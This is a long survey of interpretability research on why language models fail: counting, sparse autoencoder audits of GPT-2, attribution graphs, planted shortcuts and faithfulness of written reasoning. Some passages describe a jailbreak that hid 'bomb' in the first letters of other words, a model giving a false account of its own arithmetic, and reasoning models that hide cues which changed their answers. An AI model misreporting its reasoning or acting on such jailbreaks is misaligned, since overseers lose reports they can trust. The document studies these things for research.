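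A second explanation concerns attention, which computes a weighted average. The average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of one, so the number of copies disappears. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) works this out for a sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose each of n₀ zeros gets weight A before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and each of n₁ ones gets weight B. The share of attention that goes to the ones is

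n₁B / (n₀A + n₁B) = B / ((n₀/n₁)A + B)

Only the ratio n₀/n₁ matters. Five zeros and ten ones give the same result as fifty zeros and a hundred ones.

A model can get around this by using the special token that starts every prompt. If that token and each of n items get equal weight, the token's share is 1/(n + 1), which depends on n. Going from 10 items to 11 lowers the share from 9.1% to 8.3%. Going from 300 to 301 lowers it by only about 0.001 percentage points, which rounding inside the network could easily hide. So this account predicts errors on long lists, but it doesn't explain as well why a model counts ten items correctly but not eleven.

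Venkatesh claims to rule out attention as the cause, because attention was spread over the list about equally in the ten-apple prompt and in one where a banana replaced an apple. But all five models got the banana prompt wrong, and comparing two prompts that a model fails can't show what causes the failure. We would also expect evenly spread attention if the averaging account were correct.

The third explanation is a bias towards probable outputs. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are still shaped by their training to predict likely text. Ait Hou and colleagues infer from it that a model may give a common answer even when the prompt calls for another. This fits the letter-counting models that nearly always answer 1, and Qwen, which tends to answer 12 when there are eleven items. It also explains why models make different errors on the same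 prompts, which tokenization and attention limits don't explain by themselves.

The source of the bias is unclear. A number's frequency in 50,000 of OLMo's training documents had a correlation of 0.66 with counting accuracy overall, but −0.12 for lists of eight or more items. Before Qwen 32B was trained to follow instructions, it already scored 47 percentage points higher on lists with an even number of items than on lists with an odd number. Instruction training widened the gap to 77 points. Such a bias may determine the answer when the model's internal signal for the count is too weak to do so, in which case the attention and output accounts would both be partly right.

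### Checking a sum and combining two facts

A similar failure occurs in arithmetic, where the problem is timing. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studies why models that can work out a sum often fail to notice a wrong one. If a worked solution says that 5 + 8 = 14 and then gives 14 as the final answer, the two numbers match, so a model that only compares them misses the error.

According to the paper, models work out the sum and check the solution with different sets of components. The check happens in the middle layers, before the correct result is fully encoded. This is therefore a representation failure in the middle layers, where the result is incomplete, and a routing failure in later layers, where the result is available but the check doesn't use it.

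The paper tested this by adding information about the computed result at the point where the check happens. The models then caught many more of the errors that appear in both places, and their accuracy on solutions with an error in only one place didn't fall much. This diagnosis is therefore more convincing than most of the diagnoses of counting errors, where the repair either didn't restore right answers or damaged others.

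Recalling a fact in two steps can fail in much the same way. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall first that John Lennon performed the song, then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) found that models complete the first step in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second.

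Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the layers in between. In up to 66% of the failed cases, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This shows that the model often had the knowledge it needed, but 66% is not the success rate of a usable repair, because they counted a case as a success if any of the choices they tried worked.

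### Counting in the models of 2026

Most of these experiments used small or older open models, but Dai and Fan tested 205 models, including several leading ones from 2026. They gave each model a string of identical items, asked how many there were, and gradually lengthened the string. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

Half of the measured capacities were below about 50 items, and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 apart from a few isolated errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. These models can therefore count a list of ten apples. The weakness now appears in longer lists, where accuracy drops sharply within a narrow range of lengths. The choice of symbols still affects how high a model can count. One leading model counted up to 89 with commas between the items but only up to 19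 with section signs.

Past the limit, some errors are oddly regular. Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were often exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words or with spaces between the digits, so the final formatting doesn't seem to be the cause. An attention signal that simply faded with length wouldn't obviously produce such errors.

Dai and Fan compared the capacity of 77 models with and without written reasoning. The median change was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Some models gained a lot of capacity and others lost some. Among the open models they examined internally, one more than doubled its capacity with reasoning and another lost 40% of it.

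Ait Hou and colleagues found the opposite when the items were different words. Accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% when they told Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B to list the items before giving the number. The two results are compatible because a model that has written "1. apple, 2. chair" can find the next word in the original list, but it can't identify which of three hundred identical letters it has reached. Dai and Fan found that the two models they tested failed even to copy such a string after a few hundred items.

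Reasoning also helped models follow objects as they swapped places. It raised the number of swaps they could follow in 12 of 13 models, with a median gain of 4.6 times across the group, because a model can write down where each object is after every swap. Reasoning can therefore work around a routing failure when the task has intermediate results that the model can write down.

The long-list results less clearly show a gap between models and people. Dai and Fan say that a person with a pencil has no limit, but they didn't test any people. Someone with a pencil can tick off each item, while the models couldn't mark the text or use tools to count it. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who count several hundred identical letters without marking them, and many of those people would probably lose their place.

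## Searching a model's internal features for signs of failure

Researchers knew that models miscount before they looked inside them, and they used each probe to search for one fact they had picked in advance. When nobody knows yet what a model gets wrong, a list of everything the model represents would help. A researcher could ask the model a few hundred questions and see which items on the list were more active when it answered wrongly.

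A model's neurons, the individual units in its MLP blocks, are a poor list of features to search because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a few active features out of many. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the usual form:

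z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is a vector from the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and z holds one number for each feature, its activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each activation is either zero, meaning the feature is inactive, or positive. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The second line multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In one autoencoder for GPT-2 small, x has 768 numbers and z has 24,576.

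Training has to make the copy accurate while keeping most features at zero. One common loss, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, is

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second adds a penalty for every active feature. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss. Training keeps that feature if the squared error would rise by 0.5 without it, but if the error would rise by only 0.05, the loss is lower without the feature. Another version has no such penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

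Nobody chooses the concepts beforehand, so the features have numbers instead of names. To name one, a program collects texts in which the feature is strongly active and texts in which it isn't, then prompts a language model to describe what the first group has in common. One feature named this way, "Byzantine Empire", was active on mentions of Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire, including some in French and Spanish. A language model can then test the name by using it to guess which other texts activate the feature.

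### Forty-five prompts about keys

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried this kind of search on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. Their task is trivial for anyone who reads English. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated 300 such prompts from lists of names, places and objects, and GPT-2 got 239 (79.7%) right.

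They took a ready-made autoencoder for layer 8, recorded how active each of its 24,576 features was over the last three tokens of each prompt, and compared the failed prompts with the successful ones. Feature 17,491 had the largest difference. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a gap of 2.93 standard deviations. Language models had earlier described this feature as responding to references to cryptographic keys.

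None of the prompts was about cryptography, but in 45 of them the object was "the keys". The feature was active on those prompts and almost inactive on the rest. GPT-2 failed 42 of the 45 (93.3%) but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). No other object had a failure rate above 16.2%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that "keys" activated a cryptography feature, which then interfered with finding the right name. To test this, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at one layer, for every token of the 45 prompts. If they were right, GPT-2 should have answered more prompts correctly, but its correct answers fell from three to two. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features.

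They also repeated the procedure on four newly generated sets of prompts, making five in total. The failure rate on "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3% and averaged 85.2%, so the headline figure is the most extreme of the five. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. The features that ranked first in the other sets had almost the same gap in the original set (2.78 to 2.90 standard deviations), so they probably respond to the same prompts. GPT-2's trouble with "the keys" is therefore well established, but feature 17,491 was picked as its sign partly by luck.

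### Predicting a failure and describing it

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also trained classifiers to predict which prompts GPT-2 would fail on. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
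| The 100 features with the largest gaps | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The original vector of 768 numbers | 0.929 |

The original vector does as well as the features because the autoencoder computes the features from that vector, so it can rearrange or lose information but can't add any. Peng and colleagues describe the same result in a much larger comparison across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the features did not beat those trained on the model's own vectors.

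The prompts themselves do surprisingly well too. Consider a rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys". It catches 42 of the 61 failures (68.9%) and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes (1.3%). For a yes-or-no rule like this,

AUC = (1 + 0.689 − 0.013) / 2 = 0.838

This is practically the same as the best single feature, so that feature told the classifier no more than the word did.

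The original vector is enough to predict failures, which helps users know which answers to distrust. A description of what the failed prompts have in common also helps researchers write more such prompts and look for the cause. The classifier on the original vector doesn't provide this description, because its 768 weights have no labels. Feature 17,491 did help here, because its label contained the word "keys", which led the researchers to reexamine the prompts.

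### Failures that nobody had listed

Peng and colleagues draw a similar distinction in arguing for sparse autoencoders. When a researcher can name the concept in advance, a simple classifier or a prompt usually works better than an autoencoder. Autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is looking for which of thousands of concepts are associated with an outcome. One of the two main examples is a method that finds what makes people click on news headlines. Some of the same researchers developed that method, so it isn't independent support, but the argument also fits the GPT-2 audit.

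However, the audit is weak evidence for the value of searching inside the model, because grouping the prompts by their wording finds the same failure. The generator combined names, places, objects and four sentence patterns, which gives fewer than a hundred groups to check, including one for "the keys".

Features should have a larger advantage when the failures share a meaning but no particular word. For example, a search for repeated words wouldn't connect "Constantinople" with "l'empire d'Orient". A language model sorting the failed questions by topic probably would, even without access to the model under test. Features are therefore most useful when a failure depends on something the model inferred or failed to infer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

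*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks. It treats each autoencoder feature as a concept and uses these concepts to find gaps in what a model can do and in what a benchmark covers. It also compares its results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with those of garak and AutoDetect, two tools that test a model from the outside. A good way to decide which method is better would be to give each the same errors, write new questions for every group of errors it proposes, and see which method's questions the model fails most often.

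*FailSAE* (2026) searches for failures in models that take both pictures and text. It trains the autoencoder with information about which predictions failed, and reports that the resulting features predict failures accurately and become more specific to particular classes of object. It then compares the features active in right and wrong predictions to describe what changed inside the model. This seems useful for describing known kinds of error, but it's less clear that the method would find kinds missing from the failures used in training.

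### From a list of features to a graph

An attribution graph is meant to show how features affect the answer, which a list of features that accompany failure doesn't show. Tan and colleagues built theirs from the vectors at each layer, whereas *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses named features.

The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks. They then substitute its features for those blocks to build a replacement model. For each prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output, remove the weak links, and group similar features by hand.

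The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to features that favour saying "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they turned down the Texas features and turned up the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

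### Adding 36 and 59

The model answered 36 + 59 correctly, and the graph showed two calculations in parallel. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. If the graph is right, that description is false even though the answer is correct. Anyone who relied on this explanation to find failures would test the wrong problems, such as those that involve a lot of carrying.

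The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in contexts other than ordinary sums. In one reference list, the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 just as 9 + 9 does.

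This account also predicts that if the estimate of the size is off but the last digit is right, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash's tendency to count exactly 100 too low would fit, but that is a different model and task, and the match may be a coincidence.

### Wrong answers about half-familiar names

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it responded that it couldn't name one with confidence. A person who didn't know any papers by either man could say so in both cases.

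Lindsey and colleagues worked out the mechanism with simpler questions about athletes. By default, "can't answer" features are active when a user asks the model something. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active and turn the "can't answer" features down. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines to answer.

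They then changed the features to test the account:

| Question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | "known answer" features up | it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "known answer" features down | it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | "known answer" features up | it invented an answer |
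| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | "known answer" features down | it eventually declined to answer |

In the original Karpathy answer, several of the "known answer" features were weakly active. The model probably recognised his name, and this was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though it couldn't recall a paper. The model therefore lacked the fact and also failed to detect that it was missing.

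The experiments support this better than the GPT-2 ablation supported the claim about cryptography, because changing the features shifted the answers as predicted in both directions. But Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features far beyond their normal range to get clear effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

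Other researchers had found similar features in Gemma 2 2B but tested them only in English, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which looks at other languages too. In Arabic, Gemma sometimes confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet changing the features for familiar names still affected its answers. Such features seem to show that the model treats a name as familiar, not that what it has learned about the name is true. A search for weak "known answer" features could find guesses like the Karpathy paper but would miss mistakes that the model had learned as facts.

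### Suppressing neurons about rupees

In 2024, the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that let users look for such causes by hand. It sorted the model's most active neurons into clusters by meaning and let users suppress a cluster. They could use it to correct errors such as a Llama model's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

A reader's comment under *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, describes a similar repair. Llama said that "berry" contains no r's. Monitor showed clusters of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because the question contained "rs" and "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered 2.

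A list of active concepts makes this failure easy to spot, whereas nobody would have thought to test a counting question for rupees. But the evidence comes from one change tested on one word. Suppressing an unrelated cluster might also have moved the answer from 0 to 2, and the same suppression might make Llama get questions wrong that it had answered correctly. The counting studies had this problem when they applied their repairs to full test sets rather than a few chosen errors.

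### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one position rather than another. This matters for diagnosis because some errors happen when information doesn't move between two positions.

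One example was a trick question that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before stopping. The graph for the first word of the answer suggested that the model had assembled the word letter by letter without representing its meaning. But the graph did not show why the model kept going after writing the word, because the features for refusing were barely active and a graph shows mainly what is active.

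To find the missing step, the researchers compared this prompt with a direct request, which the model refused. Strengthening a feature for making a bomb at the point where the model had written the word could make it refuse immediately, but strengthening features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response. The model seems to have failed to connect the word with the request. Tan and colleagues found that most of the errors they could explain came from giving relevant words too little weight, so the same problem probably causes many ordinary failures too.

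A graph may also show the wrong route to the right output. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this with a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links, and the pressure to use few features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but if it holds up, a graph could hide an intermediate step from a researcher looking for an error there.

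### Features with wrong or vague names

The label of feature 17,491 had an average score of 96 out of 100, yet the feature was active on prompts about ordinary keys. A high score means that the label fits most of the texts used to test it, but it may not fit the prompts in a particular audit.

Kim and colleagues studied how common such problems are. They took 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, had three language models name each one, and scored every name in three ways. Three experts then sorted features by hand with the DECODE system, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the full set.

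By these estimates, only 45% to 51% of the features had names that fitted them. Another 43% to 46% activated on texts with no coherent pattern. A better naming prompt wouldn't fix these, because the fault lies in the autoencoder. A procedure that used only the scores accepted 58% of these noisy features as well explained.

Some faults appear only when someone compares two features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had a feature of its own. Each feature's name looked fine by itself. In a search for failures, a split like this could divide the evidence so that neither feature stands out.

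The percentages are rough because each expert gave final labels to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier labeled the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of label with a reference set, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. One of the researchers made the reference set with help from a language model, so it isn't ground truth either. Still, all three experts separately concluded that noisy features were the main problem. If half the names are unreliable, someone who finds a suspicious feature should read the texts that activate it before trusting its name.

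### False discoveries among thousands of features

If none of GPT-2's 24,576 features were related to failure, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,229 of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore used the Holm correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 24,576, or about 0.000002, the second smallest to be below 0.05 / 24,575, and so on. They found that 146 features passed.

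The correction guards against chance, but the 146 features that passed it don't each represent a separate cause of failure. When the researchers removed the prompts about "the keys", only 5 features still passed. Nearly all the others had reached significance partly because of that one noun. Removing those prompts also left just 19 failures, so some real but smaller effects may have dropped out along with the duplicates.

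A strict threshold therefore doesn't replace a second set of prompts. Running the search on one half of the data and checking the selected features on the other half would catch features that matched the failures by chance. It wouldn't catch a feature that merely accompanies a word the model has trouble with, because that word would be in both halves. To catch that, the researcher has to change the word and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

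### The cost of an autoencoder for every model

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's main run took about twenty minutes on a laptop, but only because Joseph Bloom had already trained and released autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder has about 38 million weights, in two tables of 24,576 by 768. Bloom trained one for each of the model's twelve layers, or about 453 million weights in total, nearly four times as many as GPT-2 small has.

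An autoencoder fits the vectors of one model at one layer, so a new model generally needs new autoencoders. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training texts. Lindsey and colleagues found very few features for refusing requests when they trained autoencoders only on the kind of general text that a model learns from first. To audit a chatbot's behavior, the autoencoder's training data would need to include conversations, or the relevant features might be missing.

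Shared tools reduce the work needed to study open models. Google DeepMind has released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 family, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. The most widely used models are often closed, and outsiders can't run either method on them without access to their internal states.

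## Do explanations reveal a flaw that is known to be there?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 failed on prompts about "the keys" but never learned why, so they had no known cause to compare feature 17,491 with. The cause of a natural error is usually unknown, so researchers can create an error themselves by training a model to rely on a chosen cue. They then confirm that the model relies on it and check whether an explanation method identifies it. To test a model's written reasoning, they can put the cue in the prompt instead.

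### Invented words in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran this test on models that classify short reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. They made each dataset 20% larger by adding texts with invented tokens, such as #0 and #1, that determined the label whatever the rest of the text said. The rule took one of three forms:

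- Single token: #0 means one label and #1 means the other.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Before testing any explanations, the researchers checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts where only the planted tokens determined the label, every one of these models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the usual test scores would not have revealed the flaw.

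They then ranked the tokens of each text by attribution. If a rule uses k tokens, precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the rule, so a method that finds only one token of a pair scores 0.5. The table gives the results on SST2. SST2 texts average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would score about 0.05 on the single-token rule.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
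|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in order. Gradient size is the length of a token's gradient vector. LIME hides random sets of tokens, here 3,000 times per text, and uses the results to estimate how much each token matters.

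A method that worked on one model could fail on another. The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on the two-token rules. Gradient times input was perfect on an LSTM with a single planted token, but it missed the same flaw in BERT 71% of the time.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. For the single-token rule in BERT on IMDB, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token.

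Gradient size also did far better on BERT than the average of the numbers in the gradient, which scored only 0.34 to 0.46. A likely reason is that positive and negative numbers cancel out in an average. Suppose one token has a gradient of (3, −3), with a size of 4.2 and an average of 0, and another has a gradient of (0.5, 0.5), with a size of 0.7 and an average of 0.5. The average would rank the second token higher, even though its gradient is much smaller. Bastings and colleagues think the use of such averages explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

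All these numbers come from one training run per model. The rules involve only specific words, so the experiment doesn't show how well any method finds a relation such as word overlap. The practical lesson is to test a method by planting a flaw of the suspected kind in the model one actually uses, since a good result on another model may not carry over.

### Actor names in GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) repeated the test on GPT-2 with a much rarer cue. They trained the model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and put one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. These names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, whereas the earlier cue was in a sixth of the training data.

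| Reviews | Original name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% right | 54.3% right |
| Negative | 69.9% right | 33.4% right |

When the names were in 1% of the reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review with a misleading name. When the names were in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, they still lowered accuracy on misleading reviews by 4 points.

To compare explanation methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took positive reviews and inserted either the name that GPT-2 associated with negative reviews or a random name. A good method should give the associated name a clearly larger score than the random one. LIME and the researchers' own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method selects the attention heads that most favour one label and traces those heads' output back to the tokens they attended to. It needs only one run of the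 model, while LIME needed 3,000.

This comparison favours the new method, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these names. They also warn that the method could attribute the model's output to a full stop if the model stores a sentence's meaning there. The comparison also looks only at the names, whereas a user with no suspicion about actors would have to notice one highlighted name among all the other words of a review.

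### Flaws that the user doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

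They called a network flawed if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared each network's heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag:

| Task | Gradient, flawed network | Gradient, normal network | Integrated gradients, flawed network | Integrated gradients, normal network |
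|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag in the flawed networks, but they also highlighted it in networks that didn't use it. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map than the flawed network's was. Some of this similarity may come from dark areas the maps share, but that would affect both networks.

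Such false alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network in ten relies on the tag, and that a method highlights the tag in 80% of flawed networks and 60% of normal ones. Among 100 networks, it would highlight the tag in 8 flawed ones and 54 normal ones, so only about 13% of the alarms would be right.

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. The heat maps can't highlight a missing tag, so the flaw could show up only as some other difference between the maps of flawed and normal networks. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between those maps was 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that the methods don't reveal the flaw. But scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ, though the difference wouldn't help a user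 who has only one network and doesn't know what to look for.

This is an extreme case. If a tenth of a hospital's X-rays have the tag, a user who looks at 50 of them will see it about five times and may become suspicious. The user can then cover the tag and see whether the network's answer changes. This test gives better evidence than the heat map and requires no explanation method.

No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A concept method called TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. It did somewhat better on the tag and the stripes, detecting them with fewer false alarms, but only because the researchers had supplied those concepts. Influence functions ranked more tagged training pictures near the top in flawed networks, but here too someone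 first had to choose a tagged test picture.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure for every type of explanation and argues that some explanations may reveal cues the user doesn't suspect. The two papers disagree about how much information an explanation contains, which is separate from whether a person would notice it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

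Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning were faithful, a person could find the cause of a wrong answer by reading it. Researchers test this by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the basic experiment to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as a supposed expert's answer could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

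Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if the model switched to the one in the hint. One hint only listed the wrong answer first. The other five were sentences or labels in the prompt, and they produced 10,276 influenced answers. These are all errors with a known cause, the hint.

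A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint:

acknowledgement rate = acknowledged answers / influenced answers = 7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

For the other 3,115 errors, someone who relied on the written reasoning would look for the cause in the wrong place. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size.

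Reasoning models seem better than others at describing what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges may have applied different standards. A percentage from one of these experiments therefore doesn't measure how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

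### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young also classified the same answers with a second procedure. It first searched the reasoning for tell-tale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The two procedures disagree even about which hints the models hide:

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
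|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge the first two hints, which apply social pressure. The Claude judge's results support this, but under the other procedure the models acknowledged the professor hint more often than any other.

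This is probably because a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced it. A model might write that a professor favours B, then argue for B from the facts of the question as if it had reached B independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the Claude judge may not. The looser standard is often enough for diagnosing an error, because even a passing mention shows the reader what to remove from the prompt to test its effect. The stricter standard matters if the reader wants to trust the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

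Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third figure for the same 10,276 answers. The phrase search alone gives 74.4%, compared with 69.7% from the Claude judge and 82.6% from the full second procedure. For Qwen3.5-27B, the judge and the full second procedure differ by 30.6 points.

A model may also change its answer by chance. Young asked each question without a hint only once, so we can't tell how often this happened. Moving the wrong answer to first place produced just 186 influenced answers, which gives a rough idea of the scale. If chance produced that many for every hint, it would account for 6% of the answers influenced by the stolen key but 29% of those influenced by the claim about an earlier answer. A model can't acknowledge an influence that didn't exist, so the 35.5% acknowledgment rate for that claim may be too low.

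Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were told to select exactly one answer, and a short reply may leave out every reason.

### Quotations and second-hand explanations

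Models also write explanations after answering, and some parts of these are easy to check. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two language models used the protocols of 250 clinical trials to predict things such as whether a trial would be completed. They supported each prediction with up to five quotations presented as verbatim, but 16% to 19% of the quotations were not in the protocols.

Even a real quotation may have had no effect on the prediction. *SAE-Audit* therefore deletes the quoted passages and compares the change in the prediction with the change from deleting random passages of the same length. On trial completion, the models' explanations did worse than those of a simple classifier built on sparse autoencoder features. That classifier has an advantage, because its prediction is a weighted sum and its explanation lists the largest terms.

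Written explanations might help people find errors even if they don't reveal the cause. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the evidence in such explanations with the words that are predictive in a simple outside classifier, and reports systematic differences between explanations of right and wrong answers. Users could use such differences to decide which answers to distrust, much as a classifier trained on GPT-2's internal vectors could predict the model's failures without identifying their cause.

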